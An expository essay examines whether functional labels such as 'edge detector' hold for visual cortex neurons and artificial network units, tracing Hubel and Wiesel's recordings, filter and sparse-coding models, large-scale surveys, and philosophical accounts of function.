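# Do functional labels such as "edge detector" hold when a neural component is studied in the whole agent?

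## What the label "edge detector" claims

Neuroscientists and engineers often name a part of a brain or an artificial neural network after whatever makes it active. The best-known example is "edge detector", a name textbooks give to many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. Typically, an experimenter moves a border between light and dark across a screen in front of an animal. A certain V1 cell fires a burst of electrical pulses when the border is vertical and crosses one small spot, but stays nearly quiet when the border is horizontal or falls somewhere else. The experimenter then labels the cell a vertical edge detector.

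"Edge detector" is a functional label, meaning a name that describes what a component does. The experiment supports only part of the label. It shows what makes the cell fire, but "detector" suggests that the firing also has a function for the animal. The question is whether the label still holds when someone studies the cell in the whole agent while the agent acts. An agent here is an animal, robot or program whose outputs change its own later inputs. For example, an animal that turns its head shifts every border in its view, which changes what the cell receives next.

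### From the eye to the cell

A neuron sends brief pulses, called spikes, to other neurons, and physiologists usually summarise its activity as a firing rate, in spikes per second. Light-sensitive cells in the retina drive the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres leave the eye and end mostly in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain. LGN neurons connect to V1, which connects to further visual areas such as V2 and V4. *Serial versus parallel processing in mid-level vision*, a 2015 review, also describes feedback connections through which later stages alter responses at earlier ones.

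A neuron's receptive field is the region and pattern of input that changes its firing. Its projective field is the set of later neurons it sends signals to, with the strengths of those connections. Its tuning is how its activity varies with one property of the input. LibreTexts' *Oriented Edge Detectors in Primary Visual Cortex* gives the example of a V1 neuron that fires most for a vertical bar and gradually less as the bar tilts away. Even this textbook "detector" therefore gives a graded response rather than a yes or no.

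LGN neurons have little preference for orientation, and the V1 cell gets its preference from how it combines their signals. In the simplest wiring, inputs that respond to light lie along one side of a line and inputs that respond to dark lie along the other. The cell adds them up, and the sum is largest when a border falls on the line. An open textbook from the City University of New York (CUNY) illustrates such a cell as an "ideal edge detector". Physiologists call V1 cells with separate light and dark regions simple cells. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but tolerates shifts in the position of the light and dark stripes. Any pattern with enough light on one side of the line and enough dark on the other produces a large sum in a simple cell, whether or not the pattern contains an edge or an object.

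### The response, the readout and the role

Someone who calls the cell an edge detector may be making up to three claims. The response claim is about which inputs make the component active. For this cell, those inputs are roughly vertical borders between light and dark at a particular spot.

Even the description of what these cells respond to is disputed. *The resonant brain*, a 2019 review, describes simple cells as detectors of oriented local contrast, which respond to shading and texture as well as to edges, and which cannot respond at the ends of sufficiently thin lines. On that description, "edge detector" is too narrow. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a study published in February 2026, offers some support for the label. It tested a computer model of recorded mouse V1 neurons on pictures in which striped patterns filled the object and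 the background. Of the modelled neurons, 99.1% preferred pictures that contained an object boundary, whereas most of the idealised simple cells (83.3%) and complex cells (75%) simulated for comparison preferred a single uniform pattern. Real cells, at least in mice, may therefore be more selective for object boundaries than the standard model of them is, although the test ran on a model of the neurons and the pictures were never shown to the mice themselves.

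The readout claim is about what the rest of the system takes the component's activity to indicate. In *Use and usability*, a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that a simple cell's firing could equally stand for an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a small element of a texture. These often occur separately, as when the shadow of a tree trunk on a lawn has a sharp edge but no object boundary. Textbooks tend to overlook this distinction. One sentence in Macmillan's *Responses of Simple Cells in V1* goes from simple cells' responses to oriented edges to the idea that these responses begin to "tell the visual system what objects are at those locations".

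The readout claim can be false even when the response claim is true. A cell might fire only for vertical borders at its spot, while its projective field consists of cells that add up hundreds of such responses to estimate how busy a patch of texture is. An extra spike would then raise that estimate without signalling a border at that spot to any downstream cell.

It is also doubtful that a later stage could read "vertical edge" off this one cell, because the cell's firing depends on contrast as well as orientation. A faint vertical border and a strong tilted one can produce the same rate. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, report that individual V1 neurons lack invariance to contrast, whereas a decoder that combines many of them can recover orientation whatever the contrast. They regard it as unsettled how later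 stages of the brain read orientation from V1. If this takes a whole population, then the population indicates "vertical", and the label on the single cell is at best shorthand.

More recordings of responses may not close this gap. In *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a visual neuron that responds only to long, rope-like shapes. One scientist calls it a snake detector and counts its response to a garden hose as an error, while a colleague calls it a detector of elongated objects and sees no error. They can agree on every recording and still disagree on the label because they hold different views of what the neuron is for, a question that philosophical theories of function address.

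The role claim is about what the component contributes to the behaviour of the whole agent, for example that the cell helps a cat see where a shelf ends before it jumps. This claim can be false even when the earlier ones are true. Even if later cells treat the firing as a sign of a border, the cat's jump may depend on other cells that respond to the same border, or on a different pathway, so that the cat would behave the same without this cell. Baker and colleagues make the general point that an internal state can hold information relevant to a task, in a form that is easy to extract, and yet have no causal effect in the system that contains it.

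Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, put the problem in terms of causes. A stimulus $s$ affects neural activity $r$, which affects behaviour $b$, and the role claim is about how much of the effect of $s$ on $b$ passes through $r$. If these three variables were the only ones involved, a researcher could estimate the effect of the activity on the behaviour from recordings alone:

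$$\text{effect of } r \text{ on } b = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s,b)}{\mathrm{cov}(s,r)}$$

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. But a border on a screen excites a great many neurons at once. The correlation between stimulus and behaviour may run through cells that nobody recorded, and the formula would credit their work to the one with the electrode next to it. Jones and Kording argue that words such as "encoding" are popular partly because they suggest an answer to this question, which the usual experiments do not supply.

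Some evidence goes further than a match between stimulus and firing. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment by Nienborg and Cumming (2014) in which monkeys reported the orientation they saw with an eye movement. The activity of single V1 neurons predicted the report better than chance even on trials where the picture contained no oriented signal, which suggests that random variation in V1 influences the animal's judgement. The result isn't decisive, because a decision that forms elsewhere and feeds back into V1 would produce a similar correlation, and Pohl and colleagues describe such feedback in a different perceptual task.

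### One component, one function

People who use the label usually also assume that the component has only one function, but the three claims don't require this. Later stages might use the same V1 cell's output to find the outline of a branch at one moment and to judge the grain of its bark at the next. The cell would still detect edges, but calling it an "edge detector" would be false if that meant it had no other function. Baker and colleagues note that a group of neurons may take part in many functions, and that many groups may take part in one function.

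Testing for one function at a time can also miss what a component does. Pohl and colleagues give the extreme case of a component that is active when exactly one of two conditions holds and silent otherwise. If the conditions are independent and each holds half the time, the component's activity carries no information about either condition alone. An experimenter who varied one condition and ignored the other would find no effect, even though the two together completely determine the component's activity.

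### The same claims about artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Training adjusts the weights. In a convolutional network, which applies each small filter at every position in an image, "unit" usually means a channel, which is one filter and the map of activations it produces.

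Researchers label these parts much as physiologists label cells. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give "edge detector" and "ear detector" as examples of features found in vision models. They add that features do not match units one to one, since a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. This property, called polysemanticity, violates the single-function assumption in an artificial system.

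The claims are easier to state exactly here, because every weight is open to inspection. Write $x$ for the input to the network and $f_k(x)$ for the activation of unit $k$. The response claim is a simple description of the function

$$x \mapsto f_k(x).$$

Now write $f_{\neg k}(x)$ for the activations of all the other units in that layer, and $F$ for everything the later layers do. What the unit does to the network's output is a different function, in which someone sets the unit's activation to a value $z$ and holds the rest as they were:

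$$z \mapsto F\big(z, f_{\neg k}(x)\big).$$

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls descriptions of the first function input-based and descriptions of the second output-based, treats them as separate problems, and notes that existing evaluations mostly address the first. The second function also depends on $x$, since a unit may strongly affect the output for one image and not at all for another. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions of language model features based on the inputs that activate them fail to capture what the features do to the output.

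This report refers repeatedly to two tools, probes and ablation. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect some property, such as the presence of a vertical edge, from a network's internal activity. Most probes are linear, which means they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier could use, but not that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene in the network. The crudest intervention is ablation, in which they remove a component or fix its activity and see what changes. If the network's behaviour gets worse in some specific way, that is evidence for a role claim. If nothing changes, the component may be idle, or other components may be compensating for it.

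### What it takes for a label to survive

A functional label holds if it makes correct predictions under conditions other than those used to assign it. Showing the cell the same vertical borders again tests only whether the first result was due to chance. A harder test is to show it photographs of woodland or let the animal walk about. The response claim has to predict the component's activity, the readout claim its effect on later stages, and the role claim the agent's behaviour. A label can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so "is it really an edge detector?" tends to be a poor question until someone says which claim they mean.

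A label can also hold only in part. The Harvard Gazette reported on a study in which V1 was more active when animals moved freely. If movement doubled the cell's firing rate at every orientation, the cell would still respond most to vertical edges, but a forecast of its spikes per second would no longer hold.

### Three ways to isolate a component

"Studied in isolation" can mean that the body is held still. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), the work behind the label, Hubel and Wiesel recorded from anaesthetised cats whose eyes they had paralysed. Keeping the eye still lets an experimenter map a receptive field accurately, but it also removes any signals movement would have sent to V1 and every change in input that the animal would have caused itself.

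The inputs can be narrow even when the body is free. An experimenter who shows only bars and borders can learn only how a cell responds to bars and borders, and the effect on the measured quality of a label can be large. Two quantities that Pohl and colleagues define make this concrete. Let $s$ be the feature in the label and $r$ the response. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, and $I(s;r)$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one of the two reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

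$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{I(s;r)}{H(r)}.$$

High sensitivity means that one can infer the feature from the response, and high specificity means that one can infer the response from the feature. Imagine a cell that fires only for vertical borders and vertically striped texture. One experimenter shows it borders and blank screens in equal numbers. The cell fires exactly when a border appears, so both measures equal 1. Another experimenter shows it borders, blank screens and striped texture in equal numbers. Now $H(s)$ and $H(r)$ are both about 0.92 bits and $I(s;r)$ is about 0.25 bits, so both measures fall to 0.27, although the cell is the same. Natural scenes are not necessarily a better test. Pohl and colleagues point out that artificial pictures are often needed to separate features that occur together in nature, such as object boundaries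 and changes of texture.

Finally, an experimenter can record what one cell does without learning which cells drive it or which cells it drives. Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged this limit, writing that recording from one cell at a time is necessary for understanding individual cells but does not reveal how a cell is related to the cells around it. In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that a description of single nerve cells is complete enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system (the passage is reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). Even that description included the activity a cell transmits to other cells and its response to their influence on it.

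## Recordings from immobilised animals

The work behind the label began with cats that could move. In the mid-1950s the physiologist David Hubel implanted electrodes in cats and recorded from single V1 cells while the animals slept, woke and looked around. Diffuse light had no effect on the cells, whether the cat was asleep or awake. When the cat was awake, Hubel could make many of the cells fire by sweeping a spot across a screen or waving a hand in front of the animal, and some fired only when the spot moved in one direction. Many others did not respond to anything he tried.

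Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that he changed his method because he needed to record from a single cell for many hours and keep the eyes still. Every sideways glance would shift the receptive field he was trying to map. He had not shown that eye movements do not affect the cells.

In 1958 Hubel joined Torsten Wiesel in Stephen Kuffler's laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Kuffler had mapped the cat's retinal ganglion cells with small spots of light and found receptive fields shaped like a target, in which light at the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the other way round. Hubel and Wiesel planned to use the same spots while recording from the cortex.

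### Spots, slits and a glass slide

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from the striate cortex, also called V1, of 24 lightly anaesthetised cats. A continuous infusion of succinylcholine, a drug that paralyses muscle, held the eyes still. It also stopped the cats from breathing, so they needed artificial respiration. Atropine widened the pupils, contact lenses kept the eyes from drying out, and wire clips held the lids apart. Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred cells but based their findings on 45, each studied for 2 to 9 hours.

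They mapped each cell by shining a spot of light about 1° across, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, on one place after another. They drew a cross where the light raised the firing rate, and a triangle where it suppressed firing or produced a burst only when the light went off. The map of one cell showed a vertical strip of triangles, 1° wide and 4° long, with crosses on both sides. A spot that covered the cell's whole receptive field had no effect because the opposing regions cancelled each other out.

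Another cell had an excitatory strip between two inhibitory flanks, and responded only weakly to a spot of light on the strip. A vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, made it fire strongly. A horizontal slit through the same central point produced no response, since most of its light fell on the inhibitory flanks. The map was therefore enough to explain the cell's preference for orientation.

In the 1959 sample, the cell most like an edge detector had only two regions, a small inhibitory one beside a much larger excitatory one. It fired strongly to a half-disc of light whose straight vertical border fell exactly between them. The response disappeared when the border moved slightly to the left, letting some light reach the inhibitory region.

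Some cells did not respond to spots. For these, the experimenters varied the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until they got a clear response. A "best stimulus" found this way is only the best of those they tried, which matters because they had not planned to try lines.

Hubel described how he and Wiesel discovered orientation selectivity by accident. They made dark spots by gluing a black dot to a glass slide and pushing the slide into a modified ophthalmoscope. One cell had barely responded for three or four hours when it suddenly began firing rapidly as they inserted a slide. The cell was responding not to the dot but to the faint shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, and only over one narrow range of orientations. In Nautilus' *The Accident That Led to Machines That Can See*, Wiesel, then 97, recalled that they worked this out by changing the orientation of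 the slide's edge. It took them months to convince themselves that the response wasn't an optical artefact.

The edge of the glass slide cast a straight shadow on a light background, so the stimulus that started this line of research was a thin dark bar. The result depended heavily on what happened to pass in front of the eye. If the slide had been round, the two researchers might have gone on for some time describing V1 cells as unresponsive.

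### Simple and complex cells

By 1962 Hubel and Wiesel had sorted a much larger sample, 303 cells from 40 cats, into 233 simple and 70 complex cells. A cell counted as simple if a map of its excitatory and inhibitory regions was enough to predict, at least roughly, its response to a stimulus of any shape. Such a map could not predict the responses of complex cells. One complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere within a region 16° long. It fired when light appeared to the left of the edge and when light to the right went off. No arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory regions could produce these responses, because the same point on the retina would have to be excitatory for one position of the edge and inhibitory for another.

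Another complex cell responded only weakly to any shape from the projector, but it fired vigorously when the experimenters held a black rectangle, such as a piece of tape, against the bright screen. The cell apparently needed more contrast than the projector could produce, because a projector scatters some light into the dark parts of its image.

We can use the counts in the 1962 paper to check whether the word "edge" is accurate. The first column below gives the most effective stationary stimulus for each group.

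| Best stationary stimulus | Simple cells | Complex cells |
|---|---|---|
| Slit or dark bar | 78 | 56 |
| Pair of parallel bars | 21 | – |
| Edge | 17 | 14 |
| Not sorted (studied mainly with moving stimuli) | 117 | – |
| Total | 233 | 70 |

Of the 186 cells that they could sort, 31 (about 17%) responded best to an edge. The proportion across all of V1 could differ, and a cell that responds best to a slit may still respond to one of the slit's borders. Still, "bar detector" would have been a better name than "edge detector" for most of the cells in the data that made them famous.

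They also proposed a wiring scheme. In this scheme, a simple cell receives excitatory connections from many LGN cells whose "on" centres lie along a straight line on the retina. A slit of light along that line excites all of them, while a slit across it excites only a few. A complex cell receives connections from many simple cells with the same orientation and slightly staggered positions. An edge at that orientation anywhere in the region they cover excites some of the simple cells, which then excite the complex cell.

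Hubel and Wiesel called these proposals tentative and warned against taking them literally. Nearly twenty years later, Hubel still wrote that nobody knew the exact connections behind orientation selectivity. The scheme covers a cell's inputs but almost nothing about its projective field (the cells it influences), apart from the suggestion that simple cells send signals to complex ones. The readout claim depends on the projective field.

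### What the two authors claimed

Hubel and Wiesel's main claim was about how cells respond. Hubel later described the best stimulus for a simple cell as "either a slit, dark bar or edge", and one could tell which from the layout of the cell's receptive field. The 1959 paper does not call any cell a detector. The terms "simple" and "complex" describe how a cell's responses relate to the map of its receptive field, and neither implies a purpose.

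When Hubel and Wiesel did discuss a cell's purpose, they were cautious and sometimes gave alternatives. Nine of the 45 cells in their 1959 study responded to either eye. They suggested that such cells might make objects at the distance of the fixated point stand out, or might help control how far the two eyes turn inwards. The recordings fitted both roles, although one is in perception and the other in movement.

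Hubel and Wiesel considered three possible uses for complex cells, but said they could only speculate. A cell that responds despite changes in position could help an animal recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina. A cell that keeps firing as a line moves could contribute to the perception of movement. A complex cell could also keep up a steady signal during the eye's normal small movements, which shift a line back and forth over many simple cells. They could not test this last idea because the animal's eyes were paralysed.

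They also saw a danger in searching for a good stimulus by trial and error. An experimenter may over- or underestimate how complicated the best stimulus is, and so describe the cell's function imprecisely. The snake and the garden hose illustrate the same problem, which these researchers faced in their own experiments.

Hubel and Wiesel had some evidence that the anaesthetic did not create the selectivity. Deeper anaesthesia weakened the responses, but as long as a cell still responded, it kept the same requirements for shape, orientation and speed. They also compared these cells with those in Hubel's unrestrained cats and found that they differed mainly in background firing and in the vigour of their responses. I expect this comparison to work well for diffuse light and moving spots, which Hubel had used on the unrestrained cats. It is weaker evidence about orientation, because he made those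 recordings before he knew that orientation mattered.

In *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, Wurtz (2009) described how he began recording from V1 in awake monkeys in 1966. He expected to find many differences from the results in anaesthetised animals, but he did not find them. He trained the monkeys to stare at a small target and report when it dimmed, which gave him a few seconds at a time to present spots and slits. He found cells that responded best to one orientation, could tell simple cells from complex ones, and could map the simple ones with spots. So anaesthesia does not cause orientation selectivity. But Wurtz had clamped the monkeys' heads and was rewarding them for keeping their eyes still, so he did not test the effect of looking around. Researchers have since mapped V1 receptive fields in mice that move freely.

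### Where the word "detector" came from

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave functional names to fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They chose the frog partly because its eyes hardly move except to steady the image when its body shifts. They stretched each frog out on a cork platform under a moist cloth, a position in which a frog stays still of its own accord, and used magnets to move small objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere facing the eye.

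"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" sorted most of the optic nerve fibres into four groups: sustained contrast detectors, net convexity detectors, moving-edge detectors and net dimming detectors. A moving-edge detector responded to any distinguishable edge that crossed a region about 12° wide, whether dark on light or light on dark. It did not respond to an edge at rest. Its firing rate rose with the speed of the edge, within limits.

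They used such names for a practical reason. They thought a full description of the patterns that drive a fibre would involve too many independent variables to test case by case, so they preferred to describe each group by whatever quality it seemed to detect instead.

"What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" does make a claim about readout, that the eye sends the brain a message already "highly organized and interpreted". Some evidence supports this. The four groups of fibres end in four separate layers of the tectum, the frog's main visual centre, and each layer contains a map of the retina. After the experimenters cut the optic nerve, the fibres grew back to their proper layers within about three months. This suggests that the frog's brain has some use for keeping the groups apart.

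However, cells deeper in the tectum had receptive fields more than 30° across, and their responses bore no resemblance to those of any of the four groups. For these cells, "there is a moving edge here" is at most part of what activity in a moving-edge fibre indicates.

The best-known example from this work is the convexity detector. Lettvin and colleagues moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye and got no response from the fibre. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces the passage in which they wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

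A frog will leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect, and will starve among insects that don't move. The fibre responds to the same kind of object that triggers the leap, which is a good reason to suspect that it has a role in catching food. The experiment could not confirm that role, because the frog lay still on a cork platform and never leapt.

Horace Barlow's position on such names shifted. In 1953 he suggested that certain cells in the frog's retina act as "fly detectors". Barlow, Hill and Levick (1964), in *Retinal ganglion cells responding selectively to direction and speed of image motion*, studied cells in the rabbit's retina and broadly agreed with the MIT group's ideas. But Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes them as writing that "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units". Their own title describes the cells'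 response without assigning them a function.

Barlow went much further in 1972 in *Single Units and Sensation*, the paper that contains his claim about the completeness of single-cell descriptions. He called the pattern that drives a sensory neuron its "trigger feature" and proposed that a high firing rate corresponds to high certainty that the feature is present. Under this readout claim about single cells, a neuron's graded response represents the brain's degree of confidence.

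V1 cells respond to contrast as well as orientation, so a cell that prefers vertical borders can respond equally to a strong tilted border and a faint vertical one. This is a problem for Barlow's reading, because a later stage that used only that cell would have the same evidence for a vertical border in both cases. The reading can still hold if the later stage also compares the cell with its neighbours, but then the certainty comes from the comparison rather than the single cell.

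Engineers and theorists made the word literal. David Marr and Ellen Hildreth, in *Theory of Edge Detection* (1980), started from the task of finding edges in an image and worked towards the cells. Their method first blurs the image $I$ with a bell-shaped function $G$ and then takes the second derivative of brightness in all directions:

$$f = \nabla^2 G * I$$

where $*$ means that the filter is applied at every position. At the middle of an edge, brightness changes fastest and $f$ passes from positive to negative. Marr and Hildreth proposed that "on"-centre cells carry the positive values of $f$ and "off"-centre cells the negative ones. If neighbouring cells of both types are active at once, then a zero crossing must lie between them. A simple cell that fired only when a whole row of such pairs was active would detect a short piece of zero crossing at one orientation.

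Even in Marr and Hildreth's theory, a single simple cell does not detect an edge in the world. Detecting one takes several cells with receptive fields of different sizes, because blurring an image by different amounts produces different zero crossings, some of which correspond to nothing in the scene. Marr and Hildreth therefore counted zero crossings as evidence of a single physical cause only if they coincided at several degrees of blur.

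### Filters instead of detectors

Other researchers doubted that edges had much to do with it. They started from Fourier's theorem that any image is a sum of gratings whose brightness varies as a sine wave. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of its stripes per degree of the visual field. Coarse gratings supply the broad patches of light and dark in an image, and fine ones supply its sharp detail.

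Fergus Campbell and John Robson tested this idea on people in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings* (1968). They compared sine-wave gratings with square-wave gratings, whose stripes have sharp edges. A square wave contains a sine wave of the same frequency, with $4/\pi$ (about 1.27) times the square wave's contrast, plus weaker components at three, five and higher odd multiples of that frequency. Over much of the range they tested, people needed about 1.27 times as much contrast to see the sine wave as to see the square wave, as expected if only the main component mattered. They could tell the two apart only when the component at three times the frequency was strong enough to be visible by itself. Campbell and Robson concluded that the visual system contains separate mechanisms, each sensitive to a limited band of spatial frequencies.

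This result concerns faint patterns and human judgements, so it doesn't settle what a V1 cell does. A more direct test used checkerboards. The edges in an upright checkerboard are vertical and horizontal, but its strongest sine-wave components run diagonally, at 45° to the edges. A vertical edge detector should therefore respond best to the upright board, while a filter for vertical gratings should respond best when the board is turned by 45°. Russell De Valois, Karen De Valois and William Yund tested V1 cells in cats and monkeys in 1979 and found that the responses followed the sine-wave components. This is a serious problem for "edge detector" as a precise claim about how the cells respond, because it predicts the wrong orientation.

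The standard formula for such a filter goes back to the physicist Dennis Gabor. It multiplies a wave by a bell-shaped envelope, so that the filter has a preferred frequency but covers only a small part of the image:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the distance from the centre measured across the preferred orientation, and $y'$ is the distance along it. The size of the envelope is $\sigma$, its elongation depends on $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ is the width of one full cycle of the wave. The phase $\varphi$ sets the positions of the light and dark regions. When $\varphi=0$, a central light strip has dark flanks, as in Hubel and Wiesel's slit cells. When $\varphi=-90°$, one side is dark and the other is light, as in their edge cells.

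In the simplest model, the cell multiplies the image by the filter, adds up the result and fires in proportion to the sum if it is positive:

$$r=\max\!\left(0,\iint g(x,y)\,I(x,y)\,dx\,dy\right)$$

with $I$ measured relative to the average brightness. Take the edge-type filter and give it three long stimuli at its preferred orientation, all with contrast $c$. The first is a matching grating. The second is an edge at the centre, with brightness $-c$ on one side and $+c$ on the other. The third is a bright bar half a cycle wide on an average grey background, placed on the main light region. Writing $k=2\pi/\lambda$, and leaving out a factor that is the same for all three, the sums are

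$$R_{\text{grating}}=c\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\sin^2(kx)\,dx$$

$$R_{\text{edge}}=2c\int_{0}^{\infty}e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\sin(kx)\,dx$$

$$R_{\text{bar}}=c\int_{0}^{\lambda/2}e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\sin(kx)\,dx$$

For $\sigma=0.4\lambda$, which gives the filter a range of preferred frequencies fairly typical of a V1 cell, the three responses are in the ratio 1 to 0.80 to 0.51. All three stimuli put extra light on the light region, and two of them also put less on the dark one. The cell that best fits the label "edge detector" therefore responds in exactly the same way to an edge and to a grating with 80% of the edge's contrast, so nothing downstream could tell the two apart from this cell alone.

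"Spatial-frequency filter" is a better response claim than "edge detector" for a cell that behaves like this, because it predicts responses to gratings, bars and checkerboards as well as to edges. But it can also mislead by suggesting that the brain breaks an image into frequencies and later uses the list of frequencies itself. That would be a readout claim, and the grating experiments support it no more than the slit experiments supported a readout claim about edges.

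### Efficient descriptions of natural images

Bruno Olshausen and David Field offered a reason why such receptive fields might exist at all. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images* (1996), they asked a computer to describe small patches of nature photographs as sums of basic patterns $b_i$, each with its own strength $a_i$. The program adjusted the patterns to keep the following cost low across many patches:

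$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,b_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\beta\sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the patch. The second penalises activity, with $\beta$ setting the weight of the penalty and $S$ chosen to penalise using a few patterns strongly less than using many weakly. A sparse code is one in which few elements are active at a time. The patterns started out random, but after training most were small, oriented and limited to a band of spatial frequencies, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

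The cost function has no term for edges. They matter only because natural images contain many elongated contours, which can be described with few oriented pieces. On this account, a cell's activity indicates how much of its pattern is needed to rebuild the image, given what the other cells already contribute. This is another readout claim, and it implies that if another cell accounts for the same contour better, this one should stay inactive even though its preferred stimulus is present.

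The simulation shows that a goal other than edge detection is enough to produce these receptive fields, but not that V1 serves that goal. Other goals produce similar receptive fields. In 1988, for example, Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski obtained them by training a network to judge the curvature of surfaces from their shading. The shape of a receptive field is therefore weak evidence for any particular function.

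### How much of V1 the models explain

All of these accounts describe cells that respond well in the laboratory, which are only some of the cells in V1. In *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005), Olshausen and Field made rough estimates of the share of V1 cells that experiments had properly sampled and of how much of the variation in those cells' responses the models could predict. They multiplied the two and concluded that neuroscientists could account for perhaps 10 to 20% of what V1 does under natural conditions. This figure shouldn't carry much weight because it is the product of two guesses, but the reasons for a low estimate are more solid. Electrodes tend to pick up large and very active cells, and experimenters tend to keep the ones that respond to the stimuli they have prepared.

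Hubel and Wiesel had raised the first of these concerns themselves, noting that they might have missed small cells and cells that are silent without a stimulus. In the later study they kept showing patterns to the cat while they advanced the electrode, to catch some of the silent cells. They reported that every cell responded to some visual stimulus unless it was clearly injured, although finding that stimulus occasionally took several hours.

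The largest attempt at an unselected sample produced very different results. Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute published *A Large-Scale Standardized Physiological Survey Reveals Functional Organization of the Mouse Visual Cortex* online in December 2019. It covers nearly 60,000 neurons from V1 and five other visual areas in 243 mice. The mice were awake and head-fixed, and could run on a disc. A microscope recorded the glow of a protein that brightens when a neuron fires, so the experimenters did not have to choose cells by how well they responded. All the mice saw stimuli from the same set of moving and stationary gratings, small spots, photographs and film clips.

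The team measured how reliably each neuron responded to repeated presentations of each kind of stimulus, then grouped the neurons by their pattern of reliability. The largest group, about a third of the neurons, did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli. According to the Allen Institute's summary, fewer than 10% of the neurons behaved as the textbook model predicts. A cell that works like a Gabor filter should respond reliably to both gratings and photographs with suitable contours, but most neurons that responded reliably to one kind of stimulus did not respond reliably to another.

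A reasonable defence of the textbook model is that the survey tested most cells with too few stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel adjusted the position, width, orientation and speed of a slit by hand for each cell, for hours if necessary. The survey could not do this for tens of thousands of neurons at once. Its moving gratings, for example, came in eight directions but only one spatial frequency, so a neuron tuned to much finer stripes might not have responded. The recording method also misses some isolated spikes. When Joshua Siegle and colleagues at the same institute compared it with electrodes in 2021, a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings.

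Given these points, the survey doesn't prove that a third of the neurons have no visual preference. But the points don't support the textbook description either, because nobody has tested whether the unresponsive cells would respond to the right edge. The survey also included areas beyond V1, where the unresponsive group was larger and where the textbook description of neurons as simple filters wouldn't apply anyway.

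De Vries and colleagues also noted that some of these neurons might respond to something other than the picture on the screen, such as the animal's own behaviour. Experimenters will never see a response to behaviour in a paralysed animal, however many slits and gratings they show it.

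## Arguments and simulations about what gives a part its function

A complete list of the pictures that make a V1 cell fire would not settle whether the cell's function is to detect edges. People disagree about what kind of fact would, and philosophers have offered rival accounts of what a function is. Modellers have taken a more practical approach by simulating a system whose every connection they know, applying physiologists' methods to it, and comparing the resulting labels with the wiring.

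### Function as a contribution to the whole

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, started from what a whole system can do. The circulatory system can carry food, oxygen and waste around the body. A good account of how it does this mentions that the heart can pump, so pumping is the heart's function. The heart also makes a noise, but no worthwhile account of circulation mentions the noise. Written out, the definition is:

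> Part $x$ has the function of doing $\varphi$ in system $s$, relative to an account $A$ of how $s$ can do $\psi$, if $x$ can do $\varphi$ in $s$ and $A$ adequately explains how $s$ can do $\psi$ partly by citing $x$'s ability to do $\varphi$ there.

For the V1 cell, $\psi$ might be the cat's ability to see where a shelf ends. Recordings from the cell show at most that it can do $\varphi$. They give no information about $A$, which requires facts about the rest of the cat. On this definition, a function is what the role claim describes, so a receptive field map cannot establish one.

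The definition also allows a part to have several functions, since a system can do several things. Cummins's example is a factory line that makes more than one product, where a worker's skill may matter to one product but not another. The definition therefore doesn't support the assumption behind "edge detector" that a part has a single function.

A part also doesn't have to be necessary to have a function. Some earlier philosophers had tied function to necessity, but Cummins replied that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood even though he could do without it if his right kidney were healthy. He added that the brain's two hemispheres similarly duplicate some mechanisms. By this argument, an experimenter who silences a V1 cell and sees no change in behaviour can't conclude that the cell has no function.

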